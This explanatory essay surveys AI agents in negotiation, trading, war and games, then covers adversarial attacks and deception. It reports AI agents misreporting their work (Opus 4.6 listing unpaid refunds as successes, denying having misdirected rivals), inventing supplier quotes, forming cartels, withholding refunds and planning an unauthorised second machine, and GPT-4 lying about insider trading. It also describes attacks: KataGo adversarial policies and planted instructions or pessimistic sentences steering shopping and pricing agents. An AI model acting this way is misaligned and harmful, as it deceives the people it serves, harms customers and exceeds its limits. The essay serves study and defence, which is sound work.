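In a negotiation, the parties divide what they jointly gain by making a deal instead of walking away. Suppose a seller could sell a property to someone else for $100,000, and the buyer could buy a similar one for $200,000. A deal between them creates $100,000 of joint gain, which negotiation teachers call the *pie*. At a price of $140,000, the seller gets 40% of the pie and the buyer gets 60%.

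In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students at an elite American university bargained over a property with OpenAI's GPT-5. Across 68 sessions, held at the end of a negotiation course, the AI won an average of 60.3% of the value being divided. The AI was always the buyer, so the experiment can't fully separate its skill from any advantage of that role.

The second contest was over a job offer with several terms, where the two sides could increase the total value by trading concessions. Zhu and colleagues assigned the roles at random and coached the students on this kind of bargaining just beforehand. In 40 sessions the students took 53.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that trained students negotiate about as well as professionals. Even so, one model matching professionals at one task and beating them at another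 does not show that AI is better than the best negotiators.

AI may have a clearer advantage in finding deals that suit both sides. In another multi-issue exercise, run by Zhu and colleagues, pairs of students achieved 87% of the highest possible combined value on average, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80%, did worse than the students until the researchers added software that helped the models plan and keep track of the other side's preferences.

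The largest negotiation contest mostly compared AI agents with one another. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people to write instructions for agents running on a small OpenAI model, and staged about 120,000 negotiations between those agents. MIT Sloan reports a total of more than 180,000 in the published version. The researchers also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, but were still collecting those results when they wrote the 2025 version.

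An agent that does well against other agents may not do well against people. One of the most successful agents tricked its counterparts into revealing private information. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that different tactics work against AI agents than against humans.

Purpose-built statistical programs may bargain better than general-purpose language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and such statistical programs in the same trading game. People and language models, each bargaining within their own group, achieved similar total gains. The statistical programs gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers.

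### Trading

Live trading contests are useful tests because nobody can know the future. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) describes 50 days of live trading by 21 language models, in which a high rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not imply better trading. *When Agents Trade* (2025) presents a permanent contest that had been running for two months at the time. However, each day happens only once, so a lucky model can do as well as a skilled one.

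Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how hard it is to tell a trading agent's skill from luck. *Beta* is how strongly a portfolio moves with the market as a whole. *Alpha* is the return left after subtracting what came from the market and from common styles, such as holding recent winners. Only alpha is evidence of skill at choosing stocks. Over about a year of trading, estimates of an agent's alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so an agent needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to be distinguishable from chance.

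Shorter contests are noisier because the standard error of an annual rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the contest's length. Fifty trading days are about a fifth of a trading year, so the error would be √5 × 7.2, or about 16 points. An agent with similarly variable returns would need an alpha of 32% a year, or a lead of more than six points after 50 days. Even that would be weak evidence of skill if the agent were the best of 21. If none of the 21 had any skill and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach that alpha by luck is 1 − 0.975<sup>21</sup>, or 41%.

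Wang avoided this problem by replaying three periods of the American stock market many times, showing agents each headline only after its publication time. Six models from four companies made 91 runs. None had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the 2026 period, a fund tracking the S&P 500 index returned 12.1%, while no model averaged more than 8.1% in runs with company names hidden. A simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%.

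Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points, so one run of each would not be enough to rank most of them. Wang also compared the agents' decisions with versions in which every stock they traded was replaced by a random one from the same sector. The actual decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill.

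These results are evidence against a general-purpose model being able to beat the market by reading prices and headlines, but they are weaker evidence about the strongest AI traders. Wang tested small and mid-size models that traded once a week, and compared them with an index fund and simple rules, not with professional traders. A trading firm with private data and specialised software might do much better, and would have good reason not to publish its methods.

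### Strategically superhuman agents

A system could be superhuman at several such tasks and still make a poor general or chief executive. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contributor writing as benwr proposes a milestone for the broader ability. AI agents are *strategically superhuman* if they are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The post lists three main capacities behind such action:

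- modelling and predicting the world, especially people and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions
- making plans and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting as circumstances change.

The definition of strategic power covers an agent's situation as well as its intelligence. A brilliant planner sealed inside a simulation has none, because it can't affect anything outside. The post argues that AI agents will not threaten humanity's survival before they reach human level at strategic action, but the danger is likely to follow soon afterwards. Developers would then need agents whose goals are compatible with human interests, or enforceable limits on the agents' capabilities.

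There is no good evidence that any system of late 2026 meets this definition. The persuasion experiments cover part of one capacity, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Zhu and colleagues' negotiations ran for at most six rounds, and Wang's trading periods for about a year. Any human opponents in these tests were individuals, not governments or large companies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted in the real world, but one attack on one company doesn't show that they could sustain a successful strategy for years. Nobody has shown that every current system falls short of the definition either, because no experiment has set an AI agent against a well-run organisation for that long.

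One commenter on the post objected that if people use AI advisers, the best human groups will improve too, and AI agents might never overtake them, however powerful the agents became. The post's author accepts that this is possible in principle but does not place much hope in it, because AI agents could adopt many of the same aids. The definition is also limited as a way to judge safety, because an agent that ranks below the best human groups could still raise prices across a market or help to start a war.

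### How far unpredictable opponents limit superior intelligence

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) doubts that even a far more intelligent system would dominate a war. He argues that opponents in war learn to vary their behaviour so that no single plan reliably defeats them, and that even a perfect intelligence would therefore lose a good part of the time.

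Weisiger's main example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. He writes that a better strategist might have found the best available gamble but could not have eliminated the risk.

Matching pennies partly supports him. If Ben flips a fair coin, Ann wins nothing on average, however clever she is. But suppose a camera shows her Ben's coin before she chooses, and is right with probability *r*. If she copies what she sees, she wins $1 with probability *r* and loses $1 otherwise, so her average winnings are 2*r* − 1 dollars. A camera that is right 60% of the time earns her an average of 20 cents a round, and a perfect one earns her $1. Flipping a fair coin stops Ann from predicting Ben's choice, but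 it doesn't protect him if she can observe the result before she chooses.

Something similar happened at Midway in 1942, when American codebreakers learned where the Japanese fleet would attack and the US Navy was waiting for it. Speed can give the same advantage, because a side that reacts quickly enough can wait to see what its opponent does before acting. Precision can also help. In the DARPA trial, the human pilot varied his manoeuvres but still lost to a system that could make shots he could not.

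A side can lose some engagements and still win overall. If it had a 60% chance of winning each of 25 independent engagements, it would win most of them about 85% of the time. Real battles are not independent, since the loser can change its methods or the winner can run out of equipment, but small advantages can still add up.

Weisiger accepts that AI might find weaknesses in computer networks far better than people do, that swarms of drones could overwhelm local defences, and that constant surveillance might make a battlefield transparent. He also accepts that the Iraq War showed how badly an unprepared army fares against an elite one. But he argues that advantages between well-matched opponents don't last. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting, and heavy firepower destroys even good equipment quickly, so the rate of resupply limits what clever software can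 achieve. Physical barriers also limit AI systems, which have no reliable way into a computer that is disconnected from every network.

This reply is stronger for long wars than for short ones, because countermeasures take time to develop and an attacker with a temporary advantage may do great damage before they are ready. For the gravest case, Weisiger relies on nuclear deterrence. He thinks no rational government would attempt a disarming strike, whatever its AI could do, because a single surviving weapon could do intolerable harm.

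Weisiger also distinguishes military victory from political success. The United States did not lack military power in Iraq or Afghanistan, but it could not impose the governments it wanted. He doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because no wording will persuade people to act against their core interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. This is compatible with Weisiger's view, since changing an opinion in a survey is much easier than accepting a foreign occupation.

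Weisiger's case against expecting easy victories from AI is therefore convincing, at least for wars between major powers. It is less reassuring about safety, because an AI system can make a war more likely or more destructive without winning it. He acknowledges part of this danger, noting that military AI could destabilise politics if leaders believe exaggerated claims about what it can do.

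## Systems that win on average and lose to a determined opponent

Accurate test results can still make a leader overestimate an AI system. Most tests measure how a system does on average against the opponents it happens to meet, but an enemy or a business rival will look for the conditions in which it does badly. The clearest evidence of how much worse a system can do against such an opponent comes from Go.

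### Average-case and worst-case performance

A system's *average-case* performance is its expected result against the opponents it usually faces, E<sub>σ∼*D*</sub>[*u*(π, σ)], where *u*(π, σ) is the average result of strategy π against opponent σ and *D* describes how often each kind of opponent turns up. Its *worst-case* performance is its result against the opponent best suited to beat it, min<sub>σ</sub> *u*(π, σ). The word "superhuman" refers only to average-case performance, but exploitability depends on worst-case performance.

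Suppose a Go program misjudges a type of position that arises in one in 10,000 ordinary games. Even if it loses all of those games, the flaw lowers its win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, which no normal match would reveal. But an opponent who can steer every game into such a position will win every game.

Self-play can miss such flaws, even though training rewards each copy of the program for beating the other. In idealised versions of self-play, the strategies approach an equilibrium. But Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so a real program can train on only a tiny fraction of them, and the two copies share their mistakes. If one copy wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, the other makes the same error and doesn't attack it, so they don't play the game that would correct the mistake.

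Nobody can calculate a system's exact worst case in a game as large as Go, but any opponent that regularly beats the system shows that its worst case is at least that bad. To find such an opponent, researchers can train an *adversarial policy*, a strategy designed to beat one particular system rather than to play well in general.

### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with tree search. Its search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

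The attacking program started as a random player and trained against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. A random player would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so training began with an early, weak version. As the attacker improved, it faced later versions and then versions with more search.

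The first attacker needed 0.13% of KataGo's training compute to win 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It was trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo and won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but even at 10 million visits a move it lost 72% of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end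 consumer hardware.

The attacker was bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It ranked as a beginner on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

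The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. For most of that time KataGo could save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. But it rates its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring and the game. The Go expert who analysed these games thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like his have trouble evaluating groups of this shape, which are very rare in normal play.

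Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after studying the attacker's games, beating a KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 games on a public server without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy against several top programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt.

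Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited this weakness. Years of use by experts are therefore weak evidence that a system has no serious flaw if none of them was trying to find one.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a problem. The programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can do nothing except place stones or pass, and an experienced player can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

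- **Practice positions.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its self-play games from positions that contain the ring.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against that version.
- **A different network.** KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant points directly.

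They then trained fresh attackers against each defended system.

| Defended system | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (KataGo, 2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
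| Practice positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row shows 10%, while Wang and colleagues reported 14%, because the later paper uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The 467% for the vision transformer is less reassuring than it looks, because most of that compute went into the original attacker. Adapting it took about 409 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for a day), compared with 563 for training the transformer program itself.

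Most of the successful attackers used new variations of the ring. The attacker that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version instead set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round system at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the defences also weakened the system's ordinary play, and it lost 66% of games to the undefended KataGo of 2022.

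After each round of training, the system beat the attacker it had just faced more than 95% of the time. Training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the system to stop them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. They also suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since the vision transformer didn't remove it.

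Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for such systems called *human robustness*. A system fails it if, at some point in a game, a person with ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately achieve a much better result. Every defended program failed, because an amateur can almost always avoid the mistakes that made them lose.

Another attempt to fix the weakness combines the two kinds of network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared such a hybrid with a conventional network in 720 games that started from ring positions. The original attacker beat the conventional network 70% of the time and the hybrid 24% of the time. The hybrid judges rings better, but it might still lose to a new attacker. KataGo's practice positions stopped the original attacker but failed against new ones,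 and Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their hybrid.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes tests of six defences for learning agents against 432 trained attackers. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22, differed greatly from one defence to another, so a developer who tests a new defence only against attackers that beat an old one may miss those most dangerous to the new one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that may reduce the work of finding attacks because it doesn't need to train an attacker to search for situations in which an agent fails.

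### Language-model agents in simulated markets

An opponent in Go can influence KataGo only through moves on the board. A shopping or pricing agent reads text and data written by other parties, so an opponent has many more ways to influence it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which AI agents bought meals and building work for customers from agents representing businesses. When the search tool gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

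The researchers then gave some businesses manipulative descriptions containing false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, or text posing as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest false instructions. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) did much worse, and false instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

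A seller could also beat a competitor with a better product without deception, by replying first. Every model chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, though it was only 4.5-fold in the least biased case. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the manipulation well, took the first offer every time under some conditions.

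These agents did not learn from experience, and the manipulative descriptions were fixed in advance. Sonnet 4.5's resistance is therefore comparable to KataGo's success against the original attacker. It does not show how the model would do against a seller who kept changing the description until it worked. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier.

An opponent may be able to manipulate an agent without telling it what to do. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) had language models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. A rival could change only how market information reached one firm's agent, by reformatting numbers, reordering entries or adding a sentence of commentary. None of these changes gave the agent an instruction or altered customer demand.

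Lee and Park measured the outcome with an index, Δ = (π̄ − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>). Here π̄ is the firms' average profit, π<sub>N</sub> is their profit in competitive equilibrium, and π<sub>M</sub> is the most they could earn by acting together. An index of 0 means normal competition and 1 means full monopoly profit. With two firms and the simulation's demand and costs, zero profit gives an index of about −1.95. The table shows the results when the added sentence was pessimistic about the market.

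| Model | No attack | Pessimistic sentence | Sentence filtered out | Limits on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 0.36 | −1.89 |

One sentence made the two GPT-4o models sell at roughly cost and Gemma sell well below it. A real report of weak demand might justify a price cut, but not selling at a loss in this market. Nobody had tampered with the other firm's information, but its price still moved 83% to 99% as far as the target's.

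Larger models weren't consistently safer. Among four sizes of the Qwen model, the pessimistic sentence moved the index by 0.72 in the smallest, 1.39 in the next and 0.35 in the largest. The smaller effects are less certain because results varied a great deal between sets of runs. Without any attack, Llama 8B's index was −1.19 in the main experiment and 0.79 in a later one. But the pessimistic sentence lowered it by more than 2.7 both times, while neutral sentences had much less effect.

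Both defences have drawbacks. Filtering out commentary worked fairly well, but in a real market it would also remove useful news. The limits on prices included a minimum equal to the firm's costs, but most of the models in the table still made little or no profit. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse under attack with the limits than without them. A simple pricing program that ignored text was unaffected, which is a reason not to give a pricing system text it doesn't need.

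Lee and Park don't claim that firms do this in real markets. The attacker might have little reason to, since a price war would also reduce its own profits, unless it hoped to drive the other firm out of business. This differs from Go, which is zero-sum. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses this difference in small test games. In a cooperative game, an attacker that cares only about lowering its partner's score can refuse to take part, which reveals nothing about the partner's weaknesses. The paper's method instead trains attackers that still pursue their own interests. These attackers found real weaknesses, and agents trained against them became more robust.

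### Whether real opponents could find these weaknesses

The strongest reason to doubt that the Go results apply to business or war is that the attacker had unusual access to KataGo. The attacker trained for 545 million steps and could consult KataGo's network throughout. A bank does not let competitors run its trading system, and an army does not let the enemy practise against its planning software. Owners can also change a system once it starts losing. Wang and colleagues found that attackers trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, which suggests that frequent changes would help protect a system.

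Pelrine's wins are the best reply to this objection. Pelrine had no access to the bot's network and did not need to play it thousands of times, because the attacker's games against KataGo had already revealed the strategy. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. Lee and Park's results also suggest this, since a sentence written in advance worked on all three proprietary models they tested.

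This reply is stronger when the target has more in common with systems that an opponent can study. Go programs share a weakness, probably because they share a training method. A firm that builds its pricing agent on an open-weight model gives its rivals an almost perfect practice opponent. If it uses a commercial model, they can pay for access to the same one. A trading firm with its own unusual system is much better protected, although its competitors can still watch how it trades.

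Cost is unlikely to stop a serious opponent. The attack on KataGo took about 2,200 GPU-days, which would cost between $53,000 and $160,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 to $3 per GPU-hour. That is a small sum for a large trading firm or an army. Breaking into a system to copy it would cost more, but might be worth it when the stakes are high.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They suggest that the methods behind the best poker and Stratego programs, which aim more directly at an equilibrium, might be less vulnerable. Ataraxos's record against the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer is encouraging, but three weeks of study by one person is a much weaker test than a trained attacker.

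Opponents in real contests also have a reason to hide the flaws they find. Wang and colleagues gave their game records to KataGo's developer, who used them to improve the program. An army that found a similar flaw in an enemy's system would probably save it for an important battle, and until then the system would keep winning its tests.

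## Deceiving and exploiting the other side of a deal

When an opponent finds a flaw in an AI agent, the agent's owner bears the loss. An agent can also exploit the other side, which may be a supplier, a customer or someone whose own agent is weaker. How serious this is depends partly on what the other side agreed to. Poker players know that their opponents will bluff, but a wholesaler who reads an email about a competitor's prices normally expects the prices to be real.

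### Bluffs, hard bargaining, misrepresentation and fraud

An *allowed bluff* misleads an opponent who has accepted such moves as part of the contest. *Hard bargaining* means pressing for a better deal through high opening demands, stubbornness or threats to walk away. A *misrepresentation* is a false statement of fact, even if made by honest mistake, that leads the other side to agree to a deal. It becomes *fraud*, roughly, when the speaker knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true, and intends the other side to rely on it. The other side must also rely on it and suffer a loss as a result.

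Suppose Ann is selling a van. She would accept $6,000, and Ben would pay up to $8,000.

| What Ann does | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bets heavily on a weak hand when she and Ben play poker | Allowed bluff | Ben accepted the rules |
| Asks $9,000 and won't discuss it for a week | Hard bargaining | She has said nothing false |
| Says she can't go below $7,500 | Usually hard bargaining | False, but buyers expect it |
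| Gives the mileage shown on a faulty odometer | Innocent misrepresentation | False, but she believes it |
| Invents another buyer who has offered $7,800 | Fraud, if Ben pays more because of it | She knows it is false, and Ben relies on it |
| Takes Ben's money for a van she doesn't own | Fraud | The whole deal rests on a lie |

The hardest line to draw is between lying about a minimum price and inventing a rival buyer. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but a comment on them says that, under the conventions of negotiation, statements about what a client would accept ordinarily aren't considered statements of material fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), however, the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord for allegedly inventing a higher offer for the premises. The difference is that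 a seller can change her minimum price whenever she likes, while the existence of a competing offer is a matter of fact.

If Ann promises to hold the van until Friday and changes her mind on Thursday, she has broken her word, but she did not lie when she gave it. If she never meant to hold the van, courts in many countries treat the promise as a false statement about her intentions.

Fraud depends on what the speaker knew, which is hard to establish for an AI agent. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in business, uses a practical rule in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This rule excludes ordinary memory errors, which are common, and doesn't require anyone to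 decide whether a language model has intentions as a person does.

### Cicero's sincere messages and broken promises

Cicero was the first AI system to play the board game Diplomacy at a high level against people, and its developers tried to make it honest. In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their orders at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but the rules allow them to break their promises.

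*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system. Before each message, Cicero predicted what every player was likely to do, given the board and the conversations so far. A planning algorithm then looked for moves that would benefit Cicero but were still close to what a human would play. In simplified form, it chose a move *a* with probability proportional to τ(*a*)e<sup>*u*(*a*)/λ</sup>, where τ(*a*) is how often humans would make the move, *u*(*a*) is the move's expected value, and λ controls how closely the plan follows human play.

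For example, suppose 80% of humans would support an ally and 20% would attack it, and that supporting has an expected value of 0.2 and attacking 0.3. The algorithm attacks about 40% of the time when λ is 0.1 and about 65% of the time when λ is 0.05. Staying close to human play mattered because Cicero needed human allies. A program trained only against itself might settle on conventions that people don't share, like a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right.

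The planner gave a language model the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it was trying to get the recipient to make, and the language model wrote a message to match. Filters removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan, and messages that would hurt Cicero's position, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack. Cicero replanned as new messages came in.

Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Cicero played well, but these results don't show that it was better than the best humans.

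Meta's team said that Cicero was largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024), using Meta's own game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that German forces would move into the North Sea. It then promised England to help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed it had French support. In another game, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

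Every player had accepted the possibility of betrayal, so the trick on England was an allowed bluff, but it shows the limits of how Meta tried to make Cicero honest. Meta matched each message to Cicero's plan at the time, but nothing tied later plans to earlier promises. Cicero could promise support it planned to give, find a more profitable move after the next message, and attack. The North Sea case is worse, because Cicero gave England an assurance that conflicted with an agreement Cicero had already made. The girlfriend excuse has nothing to do with strategy and probably came from imitating human chat.

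Meta answered that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy. Later tests suggest that deception was not the main source of Cicero's strength. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that it usually outplayed people through better tactics, while people were better at deceiving and persuading.

### The insider-trading experiment of 2023

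Cicero's opponents knew that betrayal was part of the game. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) tested deception in a setting where it was plainly forbidden. GPT-4 acted as a trader at a simulated firm that was doing badly, and its manager wanted better results. A colleague then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger, although management had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable.

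GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. In most of those runs, it then told its manager that the trade was based on public information, and it usually repeated that claim when asked directly. Misconduct became less common when the researchers reduced the pressure.

GPT-4 lied to its own principal, the firm it was working for. The people who sold it the shares would have lost out because it did not tell them about the merger. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old and the scenario took only a few steps. Newer tests run for thousands of steps and leave the agent to create its own opportunities for deception.

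### Vending-Bench, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench is the longest public series of such tests. In the single-player version, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

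Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, finished its single-player runs with an average of just over $8,000, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 told one supplier it ordered only from them, more than 500 units a month, and then claimed that other distributors had quoted lower prices. According to Andon Labs, the model had invented those quotes. Claude World's summary of Andon's findings says that Opus 4.6 was also buying from the supplier's competitors, and that the supplier cut its prices by 40%. The model also listed refunds it had not paid among its successes for the year.

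In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. The model also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors who had run short. By the categories above, the markup was hard bargaining, while the invented quotes were fraud or very close to it. The price agreement is a separate category because its main victims were the customers.

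Andon found similar deception in Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that it found no sign of these deceptive tactics in the next release, Opus 4.8. The model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and it earned less than its predecessor.

Andon's results can't show whether honesty cost Opus 4.8 money, because the model may also have lost money by being easy to fool. According to its system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests), cited in a post collected by Backlist, Opus 4.8 was less able to resist adversarial agents. A buyer that believes everything suppliers say will overpay, however honest its own emails are.

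The improvement did not carry over to Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days after the post on Opus 4.8, calls the new model a step back towards the earlier ones. Andon suggests that models misbehave when their training rewards it, but seem reluctant to describe themselves as bad, so they justify what they do. Andon observed the justifications in the test, but confirming the explanation would require an experiment that varied the training. Reasoning full of plausible excuses is harder for someone monitoring an agent to screen than an openly stated plan to cheat.

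### The Arena round of July 2026

In July 2026, Andon put Claude Opus 5 into the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew they were dealing with other AI systems, but each used a human pseudonym, so none knew which model was which. They could complain to simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price agreement, under which nobody would sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. The agents bought them for $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched Sol's price. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first.

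The one-cent cut was very profitable. If customers always buy the cheapest bottle, then when three sellers all charge $2.15, each makes 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A seller who charges $2.14 makes 64 cents a bottle on all of them, for almost three times the profit. An agent that proposes a minimum price intending to undercut it has made a false promise, the kind that courts treat as a lie. Customers gained slightly from the broken promise, since the agreement would have kept prices up.

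Opus 5 broke the most agreements, with 11 across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These totals don't account for how many agreements each model made. A model that broke 11 of 40 agreements would be more reliable than one that made two and broke both. The totals therefore show that Opus 5 did more damage to trust, but not that it was more likely to break any given agreement.

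Opus 5's other conduct gives more reason for concern. It proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements anyway. It offered competitors wholesale discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although the test gave it only one to run.

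Opus 5 never directly lied to customers, according to Inc. Russia, but it deliberately ignored people who were owed refunds. It paid out $8.54 over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a game. TechFeed gives the final balances as roughly $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for second-placed Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, so not paying refunds saved Opus 5 only about 1.5% of its balance.

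Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists Opus 5's balance in the single-player test as $11,181.87. Some press reports round this to $11,182 and mistakenly give it as the model's Arena balance.

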